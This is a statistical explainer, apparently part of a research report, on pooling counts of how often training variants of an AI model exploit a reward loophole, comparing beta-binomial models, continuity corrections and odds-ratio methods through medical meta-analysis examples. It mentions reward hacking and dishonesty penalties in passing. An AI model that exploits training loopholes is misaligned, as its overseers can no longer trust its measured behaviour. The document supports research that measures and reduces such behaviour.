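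The likelihood-ratio test uses twice the difference between the best log-likelihoods with and without heterogeneity, which is 2.55 here. The standard chi-squared table gives a p-value of 11%, but it assumes that the true value of ρ can lie on either side of the tested value, zero. In the beta-binomial model, ρ cannot be negative. A common correction halves the p-value to 5.5%. Young-Xu and Chan write that statisticians have not agreed on the best solution, and they recommend combining the test with Tarone's Z. This makes no difference for the terbinafine arms, since Z is 7.95. For the six variants, however, the p-values range from 1.3% to 11%, on both sides of the usual 5% threshold.

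Without D, Z falls to −0.63, but a result like this should not reassure the laboratory. When all variants have the same number of runs, Z is positive exactly when the moment estimate of ρ is positive. In the family with M = 6.36, the 31% of tables with no positive estimate therefore have no positive Z. A test with a significance threshold fails to detect the differences in rates in even more tables.

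Young-Xu and Chan want analysts to check for overdispersion before they adopt the beta-binomial model. *Cardiovascular risks and elevation of serum DHT vary by route*, a meta-analysis of testosterone trials with few events, instead cites a statistics textbook to argue that a model with heterogeneity is mandatory for such diverse trials, whether or not the test rejects equal rates. Always allowing for heterogeneity is safer for a handful of training variants, because testing first leads to complete pooling when the data are too thin to reveal differences. That mistake can be serious. Young-Xu and Chan cite an experiment with 10,000 simulated overdispersed data sets, in which a binomial analysis that assumed a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 44%.

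### How much the estimate for A depends on M

Since the counts do not determine M, the laboratory can try several values and see what changes. The following table does this with the family mean fixed at 10%. The second column shows how probable the six observed counts are under each M, relative to M = 6.36.

| M | Relative probability of the counts | Estimate for A | 95% upper bound for A | Estimate for D |
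|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.7% | 8.6% | 35.0% |
| 6.36 | 1.00 | 3.9% | 13.4% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 6.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 0.48 | 8.3% | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| infinite | 0.28 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A 95% likelihood-based confidence interval would normally exclude only values with a relative probability below about 0.15. All five rows are above that cutoff, so the estimate for A could reasonably be anything from 1.7% to 10%.

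Reducing M to 2 lowers A's upper bound to 8.6%, even though a small M means little borrowing and A's own runs give a bound of 25.9%. This happens because the beta distribution with M = 2 puts 47% of all variants below a rate of 1%. A small M is therefore not a cautious choice for a variant with a count of zero.

At the complete-pooling end, the table's bounds are too low because they were calculated as if the family mean were known. Including the uncertainty about the mean raises the bound for complete pooling to 18.8%.

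### Priors on the spread

A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of M, so it never puts all the weight on infinite M, even when that value fits best. But with few groups, the result depends heavily on the prior for M. Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes (2020), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis*, describe this sensitivity as a known weakness of Bayesian models for sparse data.

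Günhan and colleagues use a half-normal prior, the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero, for τ, the standard deviation of a treatment's effect between studies, measured in log odds. The prior has a median of 0.34 and a 5% chance of values above 0.98. They tested the prior on simulated meta-analyses of two, three or five studies with baseline risks between 0.5% and 5% and a true τ of 0.28. Maximum likelihood underestimated τ, while the Bayesian estimates were slightly too high.

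Günhan and colleagues also reanalysed studies of a drug given to children after liver transplants. Four studies reported deaths, and an earlier analysis using a standard test had found no evidence of heterogeneity in them. The maximum likelihood estimate of τ for deaths was 0.00, and the Bayesian estimate was 0.30. For a disease of the lymphatic system, with three events in three studies, the estimates were 0.00 and 0.33. Günhan and colleagues think the zeros are most probably too low, which is plausible. But the prior's median was 0.337, so the estimate of 0.33 comes almost entirely from the prior.

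A laboratory should not copy this prior for its training variants, because it describes how much a treatment's effect varies between studies, and exploit rates may vary much more. If the log odds of the running example's rates followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be about 1.2. The medical prior gives values that large a probability below 2%, so it would pull the six rates strongly together.

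A prior that looks vague can do the same. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a beta-binomial model to average a system's accuracy over many tasks. In its main analysis, α and β each have an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000, chosen to allow a wide range of values. Under this prior, M has only a 0.5% chance of being below 1,000. That may be harmless for tasks with thousands of test items. With ten runs per variant it would amount to complete pooling, because the six counts are only 3.6 times as likely under M = 6.36 as under infinite M.

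Longjohn and colleagues also construct a small example in which the result depends on the prior. It has three tasks, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items. Model A answers half the items correctly in each task. Model B also gets half right in the two large tasks, but answers 115 of 200 correctly in the small one. By construction, B is truly better than A in the small task and equal to it in the others.

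The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items, gives a 95% interval of −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points for A's average accuracy minus B's. The hierarchical beta-binomial model gives −2.1 to −0.3. Since only the second interval excludes zero, the paper presents the example as a success for the hierarchical model.

But the prior in this example carries as much weight as about 4,000 items per task, twenty times the size of the small task, and it favours B, with a centre of 52.5% accuracy for B and 50% for A. If both priors were centred on 50% with the same weight, the interval would run from about −1.0 to +0.7 points and include zero. Most of B's advantage therefore came from the prior. The example is also a single constructed data set, so it cannot show how often either method would be right.

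The best source for a prior on M would be earlier families of training variants in which the laboratory counted a similar exploit. Without such data, any prior is largely a guess, and the laboratory should check how much the estimate for A changes under other reasonable priors.

### Wider intervals for the average

Some methods compensate for having few groups by widening the confidence interval for the average. Hanada and Sugimoto (2025), in *Random-Effects Meta-Analysis via Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, start from the profile likelihood. For each candidate value of the average, this method finds the best-fitting heterogeneity and checks how much worse the fit is than the overall best. It keeps the candidate if twice the loss in log-likelihood stays below a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. That threshold is accurate only with many groups, so with few groups the intervals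 are too narrow.

Hanada and Sugimoto therefore apply a Bartlett correction, dividing the statistic by 1 + 2C before comparing it with the threshold. C depends on how precise each group's estimate is, and equals 1/K for K equally precise groups. With six equally precise variants, the statistic is divided by 1.33, which makes the interval about 15% wider.

They tested the correction on 5 to 50 simulated groups, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. The main setting was fairly similar to the running example, with log odds that had a mean of −2 (a rate of 12%) and a standard deviation of 1. With few groups, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while the corrected ones stayed at 95% for every number of groups. However, each simulated group had between 15 and 150 members, and the correction relies on an approximation that improves with group size, so its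 accuracy with ten runs per variant is uncertain.

In *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022) simulated medical meta-analyses of two to four studies. No method did well with two studies when effects varied between them. With three or four, most methods produced intervals for the treatment effect that contained the true value as often as claimed.

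These results concern averages. If the laboratory wants the family mean, it can use a wider interval to allow for uncertainty in M, but the estimate for A still requires a value or a prior for M.

### Treating configurations as a family

Tironi and colleagues come closest to the laboratory's problem because they propose treating the configurations of an AI system as draws from one distribution. They fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which could in principle reveal a low-rate group and a high-rate group of configurations. They choose the number of components using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

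In their main experiments, the groups are benchmark problems and the trials are a model's repeated attempts at each problem. The goal is to use a few attempts to predict results over as many as 80. One test used five attempts at each of the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The researchers predicted three quantities for each of 20 models, including how often a model would solve a problem at least once in 60 attempts. The 95% intervals for these quantities averaged 25 to 30 percentage points wide, and all 60 intervals contained the reference value calculated from 80 attempts.

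These wide intervals came from five times as many groups as the laboratory has variants. In one example with 3,600 science questions, again with five attempts each, the intervals averaged only 2.7 points wide. The two cases differ in their models, questions and predicted quantities, but the much larger number of groups is an obvious reason for the narrower intervals.

With only five attempts per question, the criterion selected a single beta distribution in every fit, even with 3,600 groups. It did not select two in most fits until there were 35 attempts per question. Six variants with ten runs each therefore have little chance of showing whether recipes fall into a safe group and a risky group.

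The paper suggests that settings such as system prompts, instruction formats and sampling parameters could all serve as groups, but its experiments on configurations vary only the prompts, with 100 to 265 per data set. On one benchmark with 100 prompts, the researchers used 300 answers, an average of three per prompt. Their estimate of the distribution of prompt accuracies was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 points for an older method that used the same answers. This supports estimating a family's spread from a few trials per member. But a new prompt takes almost no work to write, while a new variant requires more training, so a laboratory is unlikely to have a hundred variants.

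Tironi and colleagues' confidence intervals are also valid only if the best-fitting parameters lie inside the permitted range rather than at its edge. For the five variants without D, the best-fitting value of M is infinite, so the method provides no valid interval.

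## What do continuity corrections do to a pooled exploit rate?

A continuity correction adds a small number, usually 0.5, to a count of zero so that a logarithm or ratio can be computed. Classical meta-analysis needs one whenever a variant has no exploits. The correction makes the pooled rate depend on how the laboratory divided its runs among variants, and it gives very little weight to variants without exploits. For the six variants, the usual correction raises the pooled rate from 10% to 16%. Models based on the binomial distribution, such as the beta-binomial, don't need it.

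### Inverse-variance pooling

The classical method has two steps. The first converts each variant's exploit rate to log odds and estimates the variance of the result:

t = ln(y / (n − y)), v = 1/y + 1/(n − y)

The second step averages the values of t, weighting each variant by 1/v so that precise estimates count more, and converts the average back to a rate.

Averaging the rates directly would not work well. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, point out that rates of rare events are far from normally distributed and that their confidence intervals can extend below 0%. A variant with no exploits would also have an estimated variance of zero and therefore an infinite weight.

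Log odds solve the first problem, but a variant with no exploiting runs has log odds of minus infinity and an infinite variance. This affects A, B and E, half of the laboratory's variants. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of both exploiting and clean runs, which turns 0 of 10 into 0.5 of 11, or 4.5%. Some analysts add 0.5 to the exploit count but leave the number of runs at ten, which gives 5%.

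### Half an exploit for every clean variant

For a single variant, 4.5% is a defensible estimate. It is the posterior mean under a beta prior with α = β = 0.5, which is equivalent to adding one run from a family with a mean exploit rate of 50%. But when several clean variants are pooled, the correction adds a fictitious half exploit for each one. The table below applies the correction to sixty clean runs, grouped in four ways.

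| Grouping of sixty clean runs | Exploits added | Pooled rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 variant with 60 runs | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.05% to 11.8% |
| 6 variants with 10 runs | 3 | 4.5% | 1.5% to 13.2% |
| 20 variants with 3 runs | 10 | 12.5% | 6.9% to 21.7% |
| 60 variants with 1 run | 30 | 25.0% | 18.1% to 33.5% |

If all variants have the same exploit probability, sixty runs without an exploit give an upper bound of 4.9% on that probability, however the runs are grouped. With twenty variants, the continuity-corrected interval starts at 6.9%, so all of it lies above that bound. Even if the shared rate were only 6.9%, sixty runs without an exploit would occur just 1.4% of the time.

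Training more variants narrows the interval but doesn't remove the error. For clean variants with n runs each, the pooled rate is 0.5/(n + 1), however many variants there are. Sixty clean variants with ten runs each still give 4.5%, with an interval of 3.2% to 6.4%, even though 600 clean runs put the upper bound at 0.5% if the variants share one rate.

When variants have different rates, spreading the same number of runs over more variants should lower the upper bound on the family mean, because it provides more information about the family. With an intraclass correlation of 0.136, sixty clean runs give an upper bound of 7.7% if they come from six variants and 5.6% if they come from twenty. The continuity correction has the opposite effect, raising the estimate as the runs are spread over more variants.

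### More exploits, more weight

The laboratory's actual counts reveal a second fault. The weight 1/v can be rewritten as

1/v = y(n − y)/n

When exploits are rare, this is close to y, the exploit count itself. Variants therefore get more weight because they exploited more often. If the laboratory corrects only the clean variants, the weights are as follows:

| Variants | Exploit count | Log odds | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
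|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 0 of 10 (corrected) | −3.04 | 0.48 | 25% together |
| C, F | 1 of 10 | −2.20 | 0.90 | 32% together |
| D | 4 of 10 | −0.41 | 2.40 | 43% |

The weighted average is −1.65, which corresponds to a rate of 16.1%. D gets 43% of the weight with one sixth of the runs, and the three clean variants together get a quarter of the weight with half of the runs. Lin and Xu attribute this to an intrinsic correlation between the estimates and their variances, which both depend on the event count. They warn that this correlation can cause substantial bias, especially in small samples.

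A smaller correction makes this worse. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 moves each clean variant's rate closer to zero, but it also cuts the variant's weight from 0.48 to 0.10. As a result, the pooled rate rises to 19.8%. Adding 0.5 to all six variants, including those with exploits, gives 18.0%.

The terbinafine data show the same bias on a larger scale. Nobody stopped treatment in 16 of the 41 arms. Adding 0.5 to those 16 arms and pooling all 41 by inverse variance gives a rate of 5.3%, but only 3.7% of all patients stopped treatment. The 16 arms contain 25% of the patients but receive 7% of the weight.

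A random-effects version of the method adds an estimate of the variance between variants to every v, which makes the weights more equal. With the widely used DerSimonian-Laird estimate of that variance, the six variants pool to 12.9%. This pooled rate estimates the median variant's rate, which should be well below the family mean of 10%, so 12.9% appears too high.

### Leaving out the clean variants

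An analyst could avoid the correction by leaving out every variant with a count of zero. Adding up the remaining runs gives 6 of 30, or 20%, and inverse-variance pooling gives 23.6%. Leaving out those variants also discards all ten runs of the target recipe A.

Leaving out variants with no exploits selects variants by their results, so collecting more data does not help. A variant with ten runs stays in the analysis only if at least one run exploited, so the pooled rate can never be below 10%. If every variant had a true rate of 1%, the remaining variants would have an average observed rate of 10.5%. For terbinafine, leaving out the 16 arms with no events raises the rate among the remaining patients from 3.7% to 4.9%.

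Analysts may still exclude a variant for a reason that does not depend on its count, such as an environment that lacks the loophole. A count of zero alone is not enough evidence that the loophole is absent.

### The double arcsine dispute

Another way to avoid correcting zeros is to replace the log odds with a transformation that is defined at zero. The most popular one for proportions is the Freeman-Tukey double arcsine:

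t = arcsin √(y/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((y + 1)/(n + 1))

The Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transform turns a count of 0 in 10 into 0.306 and a count of 1 in 10 into 0.747. The transformed value has a variance of approximately 1/(n + 0.5), where n is the number of runs, so variants with the same number of runs get the same weight whatever their exploit counts.

The pooled value is hard to convert back to a rate because the formula contains n, so its inverse also needs a number of runs. For a single variant this is its own n, but an average over variants of different sizes has no obvious n. The traditional choice, proposed in 1978, is the harmonic mean, which is the number of variants divided by the sum of 1/n.

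*Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly the double arcsine transformation can fail. The paper pools five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal that had between 29 and more than 200,000 participants. Every study found infections. Other methods that assume a shared rate gave about 1.95 infections per 1,000 people, but the double arcsine gave 0.00, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00.

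The two smallest studies had lowered the harmonic mean to 85. At an n this small, even a count of zero has a transformed value above the pooled one, so no rate corresponds to the pooled value and the software returned zero, as it did for every n from 10 to about 120. Jeong (2018), in *Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation*, had already noticed erratic behaviour at the limits of the inverse function's domain. In the hepatitis data, the random-effects estimate was 1.59 per 1,000 with the geometric mean of the sample sizes and 1.96 with the arithmetic mean. Schwarzer and colleagues see no clear reason to prefer either mean.

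Doi and Xu (2021) defended the method in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions* and called the recent criticisms "seriously misleading" in their subtitle. Doi's group blames the harmonic mean and replaces it with the inverse of the pooled variance, which grows with the total amount of data. Abdulmajeed, Chivese and Doi (2025) use this replacement in *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis* and obtain 1.91 infections per 1,000 from the same five studies.

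Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, argue that the problem begins before the conversion back. The formula includes n, so it puts studies of different sizes on different scales. Two of the hepatitis studies found infection rates of 0.193% (32 of 16,557) and 0.148% (1 of 676), but the second has the higher transformed value. Pooling these two with the inverse-variance choice of n gives 0.194%, which is higher than either rate. In another example, four studies of different sizes all have rates of exactly 10%, but the confidence interval based on the harmonic mean can exclude 10%. Röver and Friede conclude that the transformation is unsuitable for meta-analysis and that no choice of n for the inverse can fix it.

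Abdulmajeed and colleagues reply that the distortion is too small to matter. In their simulations, sample size changed the transformed value by at most 0.007. They also simulated 200 meta-analyses of ten studies with true rates of about 0.01% to 0.1%. The double arcsine intervals contained the true rate 94.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the log odds intervals with a correction of 0.5.

These results support the double arcsine for large samples, but they provide little evidence about a handful of training runs. The simulated samples had between 2,500 and 12,500 observations, and the comparison did not include a binomial model. The transformed value differs by 0.22 between a clean variant with ten runs and one with three, about thirty times the difference that Abdulmajeed and colleagues found.

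Using the inverse of the pooled variance as n gives the wrong rate even when all variants have the same number of runs. Suppose each of the six variants had exactly one exploit in ten runs. All six transformed values would be 0.747, and converting this back with n = 10 gives the correct 10%. The inverse of the pooled variance is 6 × 10.5 = 63, and using n = 63 instead gives 12.7%. The harmonic mean of the run counts is 10, so it gives the right rate here, although it failed completely for the hepatitis data.

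If an analyst wants a transformation, Schwarzer and colleagues consider the single arcsine, arcsin √(y/n), a better choice, as do Röver and Friede. Its inverse does not depend on n, and it maps a count of zero to zero. But averaging on this scale, which is close to the square root of the rate, gives a result below the average rate when variants differ. With the single arcsine, the six variants pool to 4.8%.

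### Using the binomial distribution directly

All these methods turn each count into an approximately normal estimate before pooling, whereas a binomial model uses the counts directly. If the exploit rate is θ, ten clean runs have probability (1 − θ)^10, which goes into the likelihood without a correction. This holds for both the beta-binomial model and the model with normal log odds (also called logistic regression with random effects, or a generalised linear mixed model).

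The mixed model is preferable even when no count is zero. None of the hepatitis studies had a zero count, yet classical random-effects pooling of log odds gave 4.27 infections per 1,000 and the mixed model gave 1.95. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the gap to the two smallest studies, each with one infection. For the one with 29 people, the lower confidence limit is 0.5% under the normal approximation and 0.09% under the exact binomial method, so only the exact interval includes a rate of about 0.2%. The approximation therefore made the studies look more different than they were, which inflated the estimated variance between them and gave the small studies more weight.

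The table below shows the methods' results for the laboratory's counts and for sixty clean runs grouped in two ways. The inverse-variance row uses the formulas of Abdulmajeed and colleagues without their optional correction for zeros.

| Method | The six variants | Six clean variants, 10 runs each | Twenty clean variants, 3 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up all runs | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log odds, 0.5 added to zeros | 16.1% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
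| Log odds, zeros left out | 23.6% | none | none |
| Single arcsine | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Double arcsine, harmonic mean | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Double arcsine, inverse variance | 9.1% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Beta-binomial, family mean | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression with random effects, family mean | 10.0% | no fit | no fit |

Software usually reports the median variant's rate for the logistic model instead of the family mean. That rate is 5.7% for the six variants. The corrected random-effects method also estimates the median variant's rate but gives 12.9%, so the continuity correction and the normal approximation together more than double the estimate.

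Lin, Xu and Chu (2021), in *Empirical Comparisons of 12 Meta-analysis Methods for Synthesizing Proportions of Binary Outcomes*, compared seven transformation methods and four other mixed models against a logistic mixed model. They used 43,644 data sets from the control groups of medical trials, each with at least three studies. The estimates were usually close. For log odds with a continuity correction, the larger estimate was a median of 1.07 times the smaller, but in a quarter of the data sets it was at least 1.42 times the smaller.

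Large ratios were most common when a data set had fewer than ten events in total or an event rate below 20%. The laboratory's table, with six exploits in sixty runs, meets both conditions. These ratios show disagreement, not error, because nobody knows the true rates in real data. Lin and colleagues chose the logistic model as their reference because it had produced less bias and more reliable intervals in earlier simulations. They did not test the beta-binomial model.

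The mixed models failed more often than the transformations. The logistic mixed model produced no estimate for 2,131 data sets, or 4.9%, compared with 215 for corrected log odds. But 1,063 data sets contained no events, and none of the mixed models could be fitted to them. The corrected method must have produced estimates for at least 848 of these, and their size came entirely from the added halves. For a laboratory that has seen no exploits in any run, a failed fit is more informative than a pooled rate of 4.5%, and an upper bound on the family mean is more useful than either.

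Medical meta-analyses still use different methods. *Antibody–drug conjugates in advanced small-cell lung cancer*, a recent meta-analysis, uses a logistic mixed model for its main results and log odds with a correction of 0.5 only as a check. *Occurrence and Severity of Mental Health Disorders Among Patients*, a review of cancer patients, still uses the double arcsine transformation. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of 152 meta-analyses of prevalence, of which 107 did not specify any transformation. Readers of those papers cannot tell whether the pooled rate includes events added by a continuity correction. A laboratory that publishes the exploit count and number of runs for every variant avoids this problem because anyone can refit the data with a binomial model.

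## How can two conditions be compared across variants when many counts are zero?

Suppose the laboratory now trains every variant with and without a change, such as a penalty for signs of dishonesty like the one Jiang and colleagues tested, to see whether the change makes the exploit less likely. The safest approach is to compare the two conditions within each variant and then combine the comparisons. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio does this without adding anything to the zero counts, and exact methods give it a confidence interval that does not require large counts. A variant with no exploits in either condition provides no information about the odds ratio unless the analysis makes an assumption about that variant's baseline rate.

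### Why summing the counts can invent an effect

Suppose two variants each have unequal numbers of baseline and changed runs. In the first, the exploit emerges in 2 of 5 baseline runs and 8 of 20 changed runs, which is 40% in both conditions. In the second, it emerges in 0 of 20 baseline runs and 0 of 5 changed runs. Neither variant shows any effect, but adding up the runs gives 2 of 25 (8%) for the baseline and 8 of 25 (32%) for the changed condition, so the change appears to quadruple the exploit rate. A one-sided Fisher's exact test on the totals gives a p-value of 3.7%.

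The totals are misleading because the exploit-prone variant supplied 80% of the changed runs but only 20% of the baseline runs. If every variant splits its runs between the conditions in the same proportion, summing the counts cannot create a false difference between the conditions.

The choice of method has changed the apparent result in medicine too. Hayes, Lewis and Lewis, in *Newer-Generation Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, list nine analyses of the same suicide data. Pooling the trials into a single two-by-two table gives an odds ratio of 2.93 (95% interval 1.05 to 8.24), which suggests the drugs nearly triple the odds of suicide. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial, gives 0.72 (0.24 to 2.17).

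### Mantel-Haenszel, Peto and exact odds ratios

The odds of an exploit are the number of exploiting runs divided by the number of clean runs. The *odds ratio* is the odds in the changed condition divided by the odds at baseline. A value below 1 means the change makes the exploit less likely. The methods in this part all assume that the true odds ratio is the same in every variant, while the baseline rates may differ.

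Suppose that three variants, X, Y and Z, have ten runs in each condition. For each variant, let a and b be the exploiting and clean runs in the changed condition, c and d the same at baseline, and N all the variant's runs. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

OR = Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N)

This is a weighted average of the variants' odds ratios, ad/(bc), with weights bc/N. Because the formula adds across variants before dividing, a zero in one variant does not by itself make the result undefined.

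Peto's method compares the observed number of exploits in the changed condition, O, with the number E expected if the change had no effect. With n₁ changed runs, n₂ baseline runs and m exploits in total, the formulas for one variant are

E = n₁m/N, V = n₁n₂m(N − m) / [N²(N − 1)]

V is the variance of O when the change has no effect. The pooled log odds ratio is Σ(O − E)/ΣV.

| Variant | Changed | Baseline | ad/N | bc/N | O − E | V |
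|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.671 |
| Y | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.671 |
| Z | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0.4 | 2.4 | −2.0 | 1.342 |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 0.4/2.4 = 0.17. The Peto odds ratio is exp(−2.0/1.342) = 0.23. Variant Z, a *double-zero variant*, adds nothing to any of the sums, so removing it would change neither result.

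Both methods normally get their confidence intervals from a normal approximation, which is doubtful with six exploits. An exact method avoids it by treating each variant's total number of exploits as fixed. The number that fall in the changed condition then has a distribution that depends only on the odds ratio ψ:

P(a) ∝ C(n₁, a) · C(n₂, m − a) · ψ^a

X and Y each had three exploits. If the change had no effect, there would be a 9.4% chance of at most one of these six occurring in the changed condition. The best-fitting odds ratio is 0.17, with an exact 95% interval from 0.003 to 1.72. The data are therefore compatible with a change that almost eliminates the exploit and with one that makes it more common.

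### When Peto's method fails

Peto's formula estimates the odds ratio in a single step from the assumption of no effect, so it is accurate only for odds ratios near 1. Efthimiou (2019) gives three conditions for using it: the event's probability is below 1%, the groups within each study are about equal in size, and the effect is small. X, Y and Z meet only the condition on group size. Their baseline rate is 17% and the apparent effect is large, which is why Peto's estimate of 0.23 is closer to 1 than the other two estimates.

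More data does not shrink the error. In *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) simulated sets of 48 trials, with control-group risks between 0% and 8% and 500 repetitions per setting. They counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true odds ratio.

| True odds ratio | Mantel-Haenszel | Peto |
|---|---|---|
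| 1 | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 46.6% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 94.6% | 0% |

A laboratory that tests a countermeasure hopes for a large effect, which is exactly where Peto's method breaks down.

One practical advantage of Peto's method is that it would still give a positive estimate if Y's single exploit in the changed condition had not occurred. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio would then be zero, and its usual interval would not exist. The exact method also handles this case, because it can report an interval that starts at zero.

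### What corrections do to a comparison

Inverse-variance pooling of log odds ratios does not work with the zeros in X and Z. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to all four cells of every two-by-two table that contains a zero. As with single rates, this adds made-up data, but here the added data can favour one condition over the other.

Suppose a variant has 0 exploits in 5 changed runs and 0 in 20 baseline runs. Adding 0.5 to each count of runs with and without exploits gives odds of 0.5/5.5 and 0.5/20.5, and an odds ratio of 3.7. The change seems to raise the odds almost fourfold in a variant that never exploited, only because the variant had fewer changed runs than baseline runs.

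Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert proposed a correction by arm size in *What to add to nothing?* (2004, with a one-page erratum in 2006). It adds more to the larger group. In the form that Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, give, each condition's cells receive that condition's share of the runs:

correction = n₁/(n₁ + n₂) for the changed condition, n₂/(n₁ + n₂) for the baseline

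When the counts are 0 of 5 and 0 of 20, the corrections are 0.2 and 0.8. The odds become 0.2/5.2 and 0.8/20.8, which both equal 1/26, so the odds ratio is 1.

Burke, Billingham and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions*, instead describe the correction as one divided by the size of the opposite group. That also gives an odds ratio of 1 here. But with ten runs in each condition, Burke's version adds 0.1 to each cell, while Wei's adds 0.5, the same as the fixed correction. Readers therefore can't tell how much was added if a report mentions only "the arm-size correction".

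Basing the continuity correction on arm size removes the false effect in variants where both conditions have zero exploits but unequal sample sizes, and Efthimiou considers it better than a fixed correction of 0.5. He also notes the criticism that the choice of correction is arbitrary and can affect the estimate.

The Mantel-Haenszel method needs no correction for zero counts, yet some software applies one anyway. *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews* (Ades, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) criticises RevMan, the program Cochrane provides for writing its reviews of medical evidence. It cites a study of 885 meta-analyses with zero cells, of which 64% had used Mantel-Haenszel in RevMan with 0.5 added by default. In about 30% of cases, this shifted the odds ratio by 25% or more.

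For X, Y and Z, correcting only the table with a single zero raises the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio from 0.17 to 0.22. Ades and colleagues call the procedure plainly incorrect and describe a review of antibiotics during labour in which it understated the benefit by a factor of nearly two. Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues, who conducted the study of 885 meta-analyses, agree in *Authors’ reply* (2025) and note that RevMan still offers neither an uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel analysis nor exact methods.

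The table below shows how the methods treat the same sixty runs. The last column leaves out Z.

| Method | All three variants | 95% interval | Without Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.54 | 0.17 |
| Exact conditional odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.003 to 1.72 | 0.17 |
| Peto odds ratio | 0.23 | 0.04 to 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Mantel-Haenszel, 0.5 added | 0.29 | 0.05 to 1.54 | 0.22 |
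| Inverse variance, 0.5 added | 0.32 | 0.05 to 1.91 | 0.24 |
| Risk difference | −13 points | −27 to +1 points | −20 points |

The *risk difference* subtracts the baseline rate from the changed rate, which gives −30, −10 and 0 percentage points for the three variants. Z counts fully because 0% minus 0% is a valid difference. However, the average depends on how many variants have no exploits in either condition. Seven more variants like Z would move the average from −13 to −4 points, even if the change worked just as well in X and Y.

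### Do double-zero variants carry information?

Medical statisticians have argued about this question for decades. The dispute intensified after a 2007 analysis of Avandia, a diabetes drug. Of its 48 trials, 25 had no cardiovascular deaths in either group, so those trials contributed nothing to the estimate from Peto's method.

*Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* (Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene, 2007) argues for keeping trials in which neither group had an event. Analysts already include these trials when they pool risk differences, and the trials show that event rates were low and similar in both groups. Leaving them out could therefore exaggerate the treatment's effect.

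A reanalysis of three published meta-analyses pooled the trials by inverse variance, adding 0.5 where needed. In the first, on low-dose dopamine, more than 70% of the trials were double-zero (no events in either arm), and including them narrowed the intervals but hardly changed the estimates. In the second, on antibiotics to prevent rheumatic fever, more than half were double-zero, and including them weakened the effect but left it statistically significant. In the third, on heparin after hip fractures, there were 8 pulmonary embolisms among 245 treated patients and none among 292 controls. A third of the trials were double-zero, and when they were included, the risk difference was no longer significant. With a correction based on arm size, neither the odds ratio nor the risk ratio (one rate divided by the other) remained significant either.

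Wei and colleagues found a similar shift in seven studies of physical distancing and COVID-19, only one of which had infections in both groups. Including the two double-zero studies raised the pooled risk ratio from 0.15 to 0.22. They too recommend keeping such studies.

These shifts are weak evidence that double-zero studies contain information, because the correction assigns each balanced one an odds ratio of 1. In the inverse-variance analysis of X, Y and Z, the result that the correction creates for Z receives 20% of the weight. If the laboratory added 17 more variants with no exploits in either condition, the pooled odds ratio would rise from 0.32 to 0.77. Those variants might lack the loophole, in which case they could not show whether the change works.

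Under the exact conditional method, a variant with zero counts in both conditions provides no information about the odds ratio, because once the total is fixed at zero, a split of zero and zero is certain whatever the odds ratio. Chen and colleagues accept this but cite theoretical work arguing that conditioning on the total discards information. They propose another exact method, which keeps a candidate odds ratio if the observed Mantel-Haenszel estimate would be unsurprising under some set of baseline rates. For cardiovascular deaths in the Avandia trials, this method gave a 95% interval of 0.96 to 3.28 when it included trials with no such deaths in either arm, and 0.85 to 3.80 when it excluded them. They conclude that these double-zero trials are informative.

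That conclusion is doubtful given how the method is defined. The method allows baseline rates in the double-zero trials to be so close to zero that these trials almost never produce an event, which is equivalent to leaving them out. Any odds ratio that the method keeps without these trials should therefore also be kept with them, so including them can widen the interval but cannot narrow it. The reported narrowing probably comes from the numerical search for suitable baseline rates, which is much harder with 48 trials than with 23.

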